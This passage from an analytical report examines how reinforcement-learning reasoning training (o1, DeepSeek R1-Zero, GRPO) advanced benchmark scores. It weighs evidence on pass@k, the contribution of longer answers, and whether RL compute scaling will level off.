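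GPT-4.1 looks suspicious for a different reason. OpenAI describes it in its documentation as its "smartest non-reasoning model", but the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 49.6% on AIME, ahead of both GPT-4.1 and the far larger GPT-4.5. On GPQA Diamond the order was reversed, with GPT-4.5 ahead. Targeted training on mathematics problems would favour a small model in mathematics in a way that more pretraining alone would not. Such training might have used o1's chains of thought, which OpenAI could see but its users could not.

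GPT-4.5 is the cleanest comparison among the later models, but it is still imperfect. OpenAI says it trained the model partly with data derived from smaller models, without saying which ones.

### How far the training brought the crossings forward

GPT-4.5 allows an estimate of the delay on AIME that doesn't rely on the models that probably learned from reasoning models. Because scores follow an S-curve, the estimate extends a straight line through their logits. From GPT-4o's 9.3% in May 2024 to GPT-4.5's 36.7% in February 2025, the logit rose by about 2.2 a year. At that pace, a non-reasoning model would have reached o1's 74.4% around November 2025, fourteen months after OpenAI published that score. But GPT-4o was weak at contest mathematics for its time. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, scored 23.3% in DeepSeek's tests, and a line from there to GPT-4.5 is only half as steep. It reaches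 o1's score in August 2026, a delay of twenty-three months. A forecast from two points deserves little trust, but both delays are well above the ten months in the table, and the twenty months implied by a tenfold compute-equivalent gain falls between them.

The same exercise on the ECI gives a shorter delay. If non-reasoning models had continued from GPT-4.5 at 11 points a year, they would have reached o1's score of 142.7 in August 2025, eight months after o1's release. Kimi K2's 140.6 in July is only slightly below that trend. On Epoch AI's slower trend of about 6 points a year, non-reasoning models would have reached o1's score in April 2026, a delay of sixteen months.

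All of these estimates assume that, without o1, developers would have put the same effort into non-reasoning models. They would probably have put in more. According to an article summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on the later training stages of a smaller model. Without that option, the company might have kept enlarging its pretraining runs, though this appears to have been expensive. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as a very large, compute-intensive model and, on the day of its release, wasn't sure whether it would keep offering it to developers in the long term.

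Reasoning training probably brought forward the expert scores on GPQA Diamond and MMLU by about five to eight months, and o1's level in contest mathematics by one to two years. For MMLU, the gain could be less than five months. Without the training, models would probably have passed the expert scores on both tests by the spring of 2025 and reached scores like o1's on AIME in late 2025 or in 2026.

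## Training experiments: what reinforcement learning and longer answers each contribute

Released models differ in so many ways that comparing them can only suggest what reinforcement learning did. An experiment can start from a known model and change only its training. The best public example on a large model is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model (one that has had only pretraining), by adding reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and for the required format.

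### The R1-Zero experiment

During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the final score to 86.7%. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that R1-Zero scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, above both the experts' score of just under 70% and the finished R1's 71.5%. Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model was therefore enough to pass the experts' score. DeepSeek's training questions for reasoning included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, so the GPQA result did not come purely from training on mathematics.

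The update rule is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. For each question $q$, the model writes a group of 16 answers $o_1, \dots, o_{16}$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

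The advantage $A_i$ compares an answer's reward with the average of its group. $\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability of answer $o_i$ under the model that generated it, and $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is its probability after the weights change. Their ratio, $\rho_i$, is 2 if the update makes the answer twice as likely. Doubling the probability of a correct answer with an advantage of 1.7 increases its term from 1.7 to 3.4. Clipping limits this increase. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 when it trained R1, so a correct answer's term stopped growing once the answer was 11 times as likely as before. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from its reference copy, and $\beta$, set to 0.001, keeps the penalty for that movement small.

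It seems unlikely that a particular reinforcement learning algorithm caused the cluster of expert-level scores in late 2024. GRPO's main advantage over PPO, an older method, is that it doesn't need a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict rewards. DeepSeek found that PPO came close to GRPO on a mathematics test after careful tuning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained the same 7-billion-weight model with six different algorithms and got scores between 23.8% and 28.1% on mathematics problems they had held back from training.

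As its answers grew longer during training, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when it reviewed its work. DeepSeek presents this as the emergence of new ways of reasoning.

However, the 62-point rise probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. A base model continues text and has had no practice at answering questions, so it may have failed some early problems because it didn't finish or properly present an answer. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their 7-billion-weight model. Its score on MATH-500, a set of contest problems, rose from 34.5% to 74.4% in the first 150 training steps, then gained only two points in the next 300. The model is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics in 150 steps on 2,000 problems.

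According to DeepSeek, the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base also contained a significant volume of worked reasoning, and some of the web pages included answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure let the model generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones.

DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take too long to run, and it reports no huge improvement from V3 to R1 on those benchmarks. If R1's gains on other benchmarks had come from some general difference between the two models, similar gains should have appeared in software engineering too.

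DeepSeek tested several intermediate versions of R1, which shows how the other stages compare with reinforcement learning:

| Model | Training after pretraining | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| R1, first version | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 66.1% |
| R1, second version | The same, then reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% |
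| R1, final | Further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 71.5% |

In the second row, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of R1-Zero's gain, before that model had any reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek made those examples by having R1-Zero solve problems, keeping the correct solutions and rewriting them in a more readable style. Fine-tuning could therefore transfer most of the gain with relatively few examples once reinforcement learning had produced solutions to imitate.

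### One attempt and many attempts

The training may have given R1-Zero abilities that the base model lacked, or it may have made the base model's occasional successes routine. An ordinary test score can't show which happened, because it measures only pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. Researchers therefore also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct.

Suppose that a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. These are its average scores on the two problems:

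| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 42% | 93% |
| After training | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The training makes the model much better on a normal test. But given 100 attempts, the original model nearly always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

Generating exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, so researchers generate a larger number $n$, count the correct answers $c$ and calculate

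$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and $k = 3$, the fraction is 56/120, so pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of a model's k sampled answers is correct, even if nobody could identify that answer without the answer key. The specialists' scores on tests such as GPQA Diamond are for one answer per question, so a model needs a high pass@1, not just a high pass@k, to surpass them.

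### New ability or existing ability

Yue and colleagues used tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

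The base model also solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. In one comparison on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a set of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training draws on reasoning the base model can already produce and adds nothing fundamentally new.

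The base model could have solved some AIME problems by lucky guessing. Answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one more often than not. To check this, Yue and colleagues removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without showing any reasoning, then read the successful solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had solved seven of these. One case was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one properly reasoned solution. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass a whole set of test cases.

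The claim that training makes models worse at many attempts is less secure. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
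| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. After that, the model mainly got better at its training problems, and pass@256 on new problems fell faster. At 128 problems per step, the whole run went through the training set about 29 times, compared with 1.6 times for R1-Zero. The later decline therefore looks at least partly like overfitting to a small set of problems.

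The narrowing was sometimes absent with other algorithms. After a short run, three of the six algorithms matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, and all six slightly beat it on MATH-500. Generating 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 also helped. These results support the more modest finding that none of these runs took a model far beyond what its base could do in 256 attempts.

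Other work also suggests that base models have a lot of unused ability. In early 2025, researchers on the s1 project fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on just 1,000 worked solutions from a Google reasoning model, and the fine-tuned model beat o1-preview on AIME 2024. Later that year, Karan and Du nearly matched the results of reinforcement learning on some tests without any further training, by sampling from the base model in a way that favoured answers it gave a high overall probability. These results, like DeepSeek's fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, would be hard to explain if the base models had lacked the underlying skills.

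Fine-tuning on another model's solutions can also improve on the base model. Yue and colleagues found that a small model fine-tuned on R1's output beat its base at every number of attempts they tried. This method can help developers catch up, but it can't explain how the first reasoning model got ahead, since OpenAI had no stronger model to copy.

The main contrary evidence comes from longer training. In the ProRL study (May 2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mixture of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The largest gains were on tasks where the starting model was weak, such as certain logic puzzles. In mathematics, where it was already strong, extra training did less to increase the number of problems it could solve. This suggests that Yue and colleagues' result may hold for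 the short, narrow training they studied but not for reinforcement learning in general.

The disagreement continued in 2026. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) directly answers the question Yue and colleagues asked. A curriculum here is an order of training problems, usually from easier to harder. Epoch AI also argues in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of test-time compute could achieve before, including many of METR's, but it offers no experiment to support this.

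The GRPO formula explains why a curriculum might work. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^{16}$. At a success rate of 10%, that chance is 81%, so training usually has a correct answer to reinforce. At 0.1%, it is 1.6%, and the problem almost never contributes to training. If practice on easier, related problems first raises the success rate to 1%, the chance rises to 15%, and training on the harder problem can then raise the success rate further.

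On this view, the two sides differ partly over a matter of degree. A base model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including a correct proof. It seems odd to call that an existing ability if the proof wouldn't appear in a million attempts, and the 256 attempts in pass@256 are too few to distinguish one chance in a million from none. For problems that a base model solves once in a hundred attempts, "making existing ability reliable" describes the training well. Long training that moves step by step from those problems to much harder ones can fairly be said to add ability, even though each step only reinforces something the model already did.

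The experiments slightly favour the first description for o1. The gains in small models came quickly and from little data, and even DeepSeek credits its base model with substantial potential for complex reasoning. But nobody outside OpenAI can run o1's base model a thousand times on each AIME problem, and none of the small-model experiments used close to as much compute as R1-Zero.

### What the answer would mean for the trend

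If the training only draws out ability that pretraining has already created, developers can probably get its benefit only once per base model. A better base model would start higher and gain about as much, so reasoning models would stay a constant distance ahead of models without the training. This one-time jump fits the nearly constant lead of 5.5 to 6.7 ECI points in four of the five matched pairs, although those comparisons are rough.

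A one-time gain can still arrive gradually. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the base model solved 69% of the new problems within 256 attempts, while the best trained versions solved 28% in a single attempt, so more than 40 percentage points of existing ability were still unused. Closing such a gap through better training could take years, and on a graph this would look like a temporarily faster trend.

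If training adds ability, there is no such ceiling, and more training or better problems could keep raising scores without a better base model. The lead over models without the training would tend to grow. This would support a lasting speed-up in the trend, as long as further gains didn't become too expensive.

Which of these answers is right matters less for explaining the late 2024 scores. GPT-4o solved only 9.3% of AIME problems when given one attempt at each, however many it might have solved with a thousand. Training a model to usually solve problems it had solved only once in a hundred attempts would be enough to push its score past expert level.

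### Separating the training from the longer answers

Reasoning models also use far more computation on each question. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximal test-time compute setting for most of its published results, so even a single attempt could involve a very long chain of thought. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o therefore mixes the effect of the training with that of the longer chains of thought.

GPT-4o gained little when OpenAI used more computation to give it more attempts at each question. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised its GPQA Diamond score from 50.6% to 56.1%, still far below the experts. o1's score rose from 77.3% to 78.0%. On AIME, this voting added four points for GPT-4o and nine for o1. Voting helps only if the right answer is already the most common one, so it recovers little of the ability that pass@k can reveal.

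o1 was also unimpressive when it had little time to think. OpenAI published a graph of its AIME score at different amounts of test-time compute, without numbers on the compute axis. By the reading that Epoch AI discusses, a hundredfold increase took o1 from around 20% to around 80%. At the low end of that range, the trained model was only about ten points ahead of GPT-4o.

This graph gives little evidence that o1 used its extra compute cleverly. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that plain repeated sampling produces similar curves, with scores rising roughly in line with the logarithm of compute until they near the top. This requires a way to recognise the correct answer among the samples. Forethought guesses that o1 does better than repeated sampling, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

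Users can turn off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking or limit its length, so its gains can be divided more finely between training and test-time compute. Ho and Berg at Epoch AI compared the model's compute-equivalent gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with thinking on and with it off. They attributed the gain with thinking off to training and the rest to test-time compute, and found a roughly even split. Because these gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about three from each.

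The split overstates the contribution of training, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with thinking off. The philosopher Toby Ord used the same data to correct for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and drew a line through the results to estimate what it would score if it wrote only as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Any lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet at that length comes from training alone, and the rest comes from writing more.

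| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer answers were up to 30 times as long on the MATH problems and more than 10 times on GPQA Diamond. Ord admits that the extreme share for Mock AIME, where the scores start close to zero, comes partly from using a straight line. He reports that with S-curves, the gain at equal length is still much smaller than the gain from longer answers. His result also depends on Claude 3.5 Sonnet being the model that Anthropic trained further. If Anthropic had improved the underlying model in other ways, some of the gain at equal length would come from those improvements, and even less from the reasoning training.

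Reinforcement learning made longer answers useful, so we can't credit most of the gains to length alone. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, says most of the training's benefit comes from letting models use longer chains of thought productively. His percentages measure how much a trained model would lose if it had to be brief, not how much an untrained model would gain by writing 30 times as much.

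OpenAI's figures for AIME 2024 come closest to filling in that missing case:

| | Little test-time compute | Much more test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% (one answer) | 13.4% (vote among 64 answers) |
| o1 | About 20% (low end of OpenAI's graph) | 74.4% (one long answer) |

Training without much thinking time adds about 11 points, and extra compute without the training adds about 4. If the two effects simply added together, o1 with plenty of compute would score about 24%, but it scored 50 points more than that. These numbers are rough, since one comes from a graph without a compute scale, and voting among 64 short answers differs from writing one long one. But even if any one of them were off by ten points, most of the gain would still depend on having both the training and the compute, so it can't sensibly be divided between them.

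### Whether the cost of longer answers persists

The more of the gain that came from longer answers, the harder the trend will be to continue, because developers pay for training once but pay for a longer answer every time someone asks a question. Making answers 30 times longer raises the cost per question roughly 30-fold, and few customers would accept several such increases in a row. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that much recent progress on advanced benchmarks has only been possible with more costly models, but also that the price of reaching any given score has fallen very fast.

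Epoch AI makes the same point in its February 2026 reply to Ord. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that pace, a 30-fold increase in cost is reversed in about a year and a half to two years.

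Some of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware and more efficient software, but the FrontierMath example shows that later models also needed far fewer tokens. A smaller model can learn to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, and developers can train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. A new ability may therefore appear first in long answers, and later training may make much of that length unnecessary. Epoch AI warns that the fall in cost may partly reflect the use of benchmarks, on which small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well.

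Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that an increase in computation may reflect a larger task rather than extra spending to raise a score. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term inference scaling for gains that come from spending more as a fraction of what a person would cost. A model that takes ten times as many steps on a job ten times as long does not meet this definition. Redwood Research estimates that models complete tasks at their METR time horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this fraction has not risen as the tasks got longer.

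This is a good defence of the time-horizon trend, but it applies less well to the scores of late 2024. AIME problems did not get longer between GPT-4o and o1, so the extra tokens produced a higher score on the same work. The o3 preview's best result on ARC-AGI-1 is the clearest case, since it cost about 900 times as much per puzzle as paying a person to solve it.

### One cause or several

"Reasoning-model training" covers at least three things that a developer could in principle do separately: using a base model that already solves hard problems occasionally, rewarding those successes with reinforcement learning, and letting the model write at great length before answering. The experiments suggest that all three were necessary for o1's scores in mathematics. With a weak base model, there would have been too few successes to reward, which may partly explain why related techniques from 2022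 had no comparable effect.

It is reasonable to treat reinforcement learning as the cause of the gains and longer answers as the main way it took effect. In the R1-Zero experiment, DeepSeek changed only the training, and the answers grew longer even though length was not rewarded. When DeepSeek then allowed even longer answers, both length and accuracy jumped. Reinforcement learning also had a smaller effect that did not depend on length. In DeepSeek's test on its older V2.5 model, the programming score rose while the answers hardly got longer.

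A rough calculation suggests that the crossings on GPQA Diamond and AIME depended on longer answers. About 37% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on GPQA Diamond came from training, measured at equal answer length. If the same share applied to o1, training without longer answers would have raised GPT-4o's 50.6% to about 61%, short of the experts' score. On the same assumption, o1 would have scored about 20% on AIME. On MMLU, GPT-4o needed less than two more points, so almost any improvement would have been enough.

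## Scaling studies: whether the gains from reinforcement learning run out

Whether the faster trend lasts depends on how much each increase in reinforcement learning improves a model and how long developers can afford to keep making increases. Progress could slow even while the method still works if the next increase costs too much.

### o1's two curves

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME with one answer per problem. Accuracy rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning in the first graph and with the compute used while answering in the second. Both compute axes are logarithmic and the points in each graph lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points within each graph.

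The original graphs had no numbers on their compute axes. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses a later version that marks relative amounts. Accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with a hundredfold increase in training compute, and from about 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in compute per answer. A graph from the launch of o3 extends the training result. From the earliest version of o1 to the finished o3, training compute grew ten-thousandfold and the score on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. Both training graphs show a gain of about 16 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

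OpenAI has never published the absolute amounts of compute, so outsiders can't tell whether o1's reinforcement learning used a thousandth of its pretraining compute or a tenth. The graphs also don't show how long the answers were at each stage of training. R1-Zero's answers got longer during training, and if o1's did too, part of the rise in the training graph came from longer answers. Both graphs cover only AIME, where a program can check every answer, so they are weak evidence about other subjects.

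### How reinforcement learning catches up with pretraining

Steady gains from each tenfold increase produce fast progress only while tenfold increases are cheap. If reinforcement learning takes $r$ times as much compute as pretraining, then ten times as much of it multiplies the total compute for training by

$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

The total rises by only 9% when $r = 0.01$, by a factor of 1.8 when $r = 0.1$, and by a factor of 5.5 when $r = 1$, where the two stages are equal.

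In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the period when reinforcement learning needs relatively little compute could end within about a year if that compute kept growing as fast as it had between o1 and o3, and that progress in reasoning models might then slow.

The table below starts from Epoch AI's estimates for R1 and for the largest training runs. It assumes that compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold every four months and total compute grows fourfold every year.

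| Date | Reinforcement learning (operations) | Largest training runs, in total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 6 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.6% |
| May 2025 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 4% |
| September 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 24% |
| January 2026 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | Over 100%, so impossible |

On these assumptions, the compute used for reinforcement learning would equal the compute used for pretraining in about October 2025. Its growth would then have to slow from a thousandfold a year to fourfold, the growth rate of total compute. That is a drop from three tenfold increases a year to 0.6, so if each tenfold increase still improved models by the same amount, reinforcement learning would improve them a fifth as fast as before.

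The starting amount of reinforcement learning compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used about 20% as much compute as pretraining DeepSeek-V3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75% for R1-Zero, or 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The two models were trained differently, but Epoch AI's figure looks too high. It assumes that DeepSeek generated about 2 trillion tokens, whereas R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers could have totaled at most 0.35 trillion, given their maximum length. Still, starting from a fifth as much compute delays the meeting point by less than four months, to early 2026.

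Other published models are less useful for judging how much reinforcement learning o1 needed. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored well with fewer than 10²⁰ operations of reinforcement learning, under 0.01% of its pretraining compute. But Microsoft had first fine-tuned it on reasoning written by o3-mini, a shortcut that OpenAI didn't have for o1.

Epoch AI saw obstacles besides the cost of chips. Developers might run out of hard problems with checkable answers, and they might have to run many side experiments to find out which problems and rewards work. But if better data or algorithms caused most of the progress in reasoning models so far, models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed.

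Companies have published little about what happened next. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart on which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pretraining. If the chart is accurate, xAI reached equal compute for the two stages even earlier than the table implies. OpenAI gave no figure for GPT-5. Ord suggests it had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. He bases this on o3 needing roughly three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, the same ratio he had measured between o1 and o3. This is only a guess, since a better base model could also reach the same scores with fewer tokens. In November 2025, he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from using equal compute for the two stages.

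### How much each increase is worth

Ord argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly, starting from the slopes of o1's two graphs. The training line is half as steep as the line for computation per answer, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in training. Matching the gain from 100 times more computation per answer therefore takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

He then compares both with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Two earlier studies estimated that such a step has about the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase in computation per answer. By Ord's ratio, reinforcement learning compute would have to increase a millionfold to match it. He estimates that developers had already increased it by about that much by late 2025, while at most doubling the total cost of training. The next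 millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. He calculates that for Grok 4, this would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres as large as the one that held them all, and using five years of the world's electricity.

If these rates are right, they would produce a temporary speed-up of about the size seen in the trend statistics. A thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning has the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining. At the pace from o1 to o3, reinforcement learning would have added the equivalent of 10× more pretraining each year to the usual 4× growth in compute, for a total of 40×. After the catch-up, fourfold growth in reinforcement learning adds the equivalent of only 1.6×, for a total of about 6×. On a logarithmic scale, compute-driven progress would first run at 2.7 times its old pace and then fall to 1.3 times. Better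 methods also contribute to progress, so the real changes would be smaller, but the slowdown should still be visible on the ECI.

The comparison with pretraining is the weakest part of Ord's argument. It combines two rough exchange rates, one from a single company's results on one mathematics contest, and extrapolates them over six tenfold increases. A reader of Ord's original post also objected that reinforcement learning raises the level at which more thinking stops helping, so a model without it might never catch up, however long it thought. In that case, no exchange rate would apply. Ord replied that this benefit comes mostly through longer chains of thought, which remain expensive to use.

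Another objection concerned the reason for the shallow slope. Ord had pointed out that reinforcement learning gets very little information from each operation, because a model may write thousands of tokens and receive only one mark for them. A reader replied that a constant handicap would move the line to the right without making it less steep. Ord accepted this, and the discussion turned to a better explanation, the growing length of answers. In DeepSeek's training, answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If $n$ is the number of steps and $C$ the total compute, then

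$$C \propto n^2, \qquad \log n = \tfrac{1}{2}\log C + \text{constant}$$

A hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps, which by itself halves the slope on a logarithmic graph. Developers could reduce the problem by controlling the length of answers during training.

The same reader guessed that a gain worth 100 times more pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, rather than the million times Ord estimated. At fourfold growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes about five years and a millionfold increase about ten. The lower estimate is much more favorable to reinforcement learning than Ord's, but it still implies far slower gains than those of 2024 and 2025.

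### What sets the ceiling

Controlled experiments can test whether the gains run out for a given model. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of computation on one AI chip) to train models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems that they had held back, and fitted the results with

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

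Here $R_C$ is the score after training with compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting score and $A$ is the ceiling. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it improves. In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the best method tested had a $B$ of about 2. A model on such a curve has made 20% of its gain at half the midpoint compute, 80% at twice the midpoint and 94% at four times, so any further compute can add only the remaining 6%.

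The curve predicts later results well. In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion weights, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. Using an S-curve assumes that the gains level off, but not at what score. In a comparison of training methods, the best one levelled off at solving about 61% of the held-back problems, with an error of about two points.

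Different methods had different ceilings. Storing the numbers in the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one test, with no additional compute. Better versions of the update rule, training on more problems per step, and allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, although longer answers slowed early progress. Other changes, such as how the method scales the advantages within a group, mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. This division is not clear-cut, because the ceiling hardly moved when the researchers removed one component at a time from their final method, even when they removed the extra precision.

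Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model from Meta. It outperformed the small model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher ceiling. A developer can therefore raise the ceiling by improving the base model, usually through more or better pretraining.

Khatri and colleagues' curves are far steeper than OpenAI's. With $B = 2$, going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes four times as much compute, whereas by Ord's reading of OpenAI's graphs, raising the AIME score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much. One likely reason is that Khatri and colleagues kept the model and its roughly 53,000 problems fixed, so more compute only meant going through the same problems again. OpenAI could add harder problems and allow longer answers, and it may have changed the base model between o1 and o3. OpenAI's long straight line may therefore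 consist of several short S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last. If so, the gains required repeated improvements like these as well as more compute.

Work on game-playing agents fits this reading. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in two video-game environments, increasing model size with the compute budget. They gave the agents Elo ratings, as in chess, by comparing their results on the same levels. For each tenfold increase in compute, the ratings rose by 224 points in one game and 241 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute would beat one with less about 79% of the time. The trend held well enough to predict results at up to 100 times more compute. Ordinary game scores were much less predictable, so the choice of measure can affect whether progress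 seems to continue smoothly.

These agents had no pretraining on text, which limits the comparison with language models. Zheng and colleagues also argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment, because in one game the best model size did not always increase with compute.

Other papers examine how to allocate a given compute budget. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) keeps total compute roughly fixed and varies how much goes to uses such as model size and feedback. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines the compute used to sample answers during training. Better allocation could prolong the gains, but an experiment with a fixed budget can't show whether a much larger budget would be worth the money.

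### A forecast that progress will level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, put dates on the idea that the gains will run out. They model METR's time horizon $h$ as the product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

The S-shaped curves $b$ and $r$ depend on a model's release date $d$, and $r$ is zero for models without reasoning. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the size of each contribution. According to this model, base abilities began to level off just as reasoning-model training arrived, and the gains from reasoning made the overall trend look like uninterrupted exponential growth.

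The base curve's estimated turning point is 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve's is 6 June 2026. An S-curve of this kind has reached half its final height at its turning point, so it can at most double after that. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

The data provide little support for these dates. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025, and judged the fit on the same models. Their curve had a smaller squared error than METR's exponential (204 against 340), but it has more parameters. The error is also measured in minutes, so the few newest models, which have the longest horizons, account for most of it. METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives older models more weight. Ge and colleagues say the comparison is not rigorous.

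The split between base ability and reasoning is even less certain. The last non-reasoning model in the data is the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, released a month before the supposed turning point of the base curve, so the data can't show base ability levelling off after that point. The eventual plateau also follows from the formula, since a product of two S-curves has to flatten. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their model as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a rigorous forecast.

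They also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons, and its turning point fell on 6 June 2025. The record at that time was about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in their data, had a horizon of 289 minutes.

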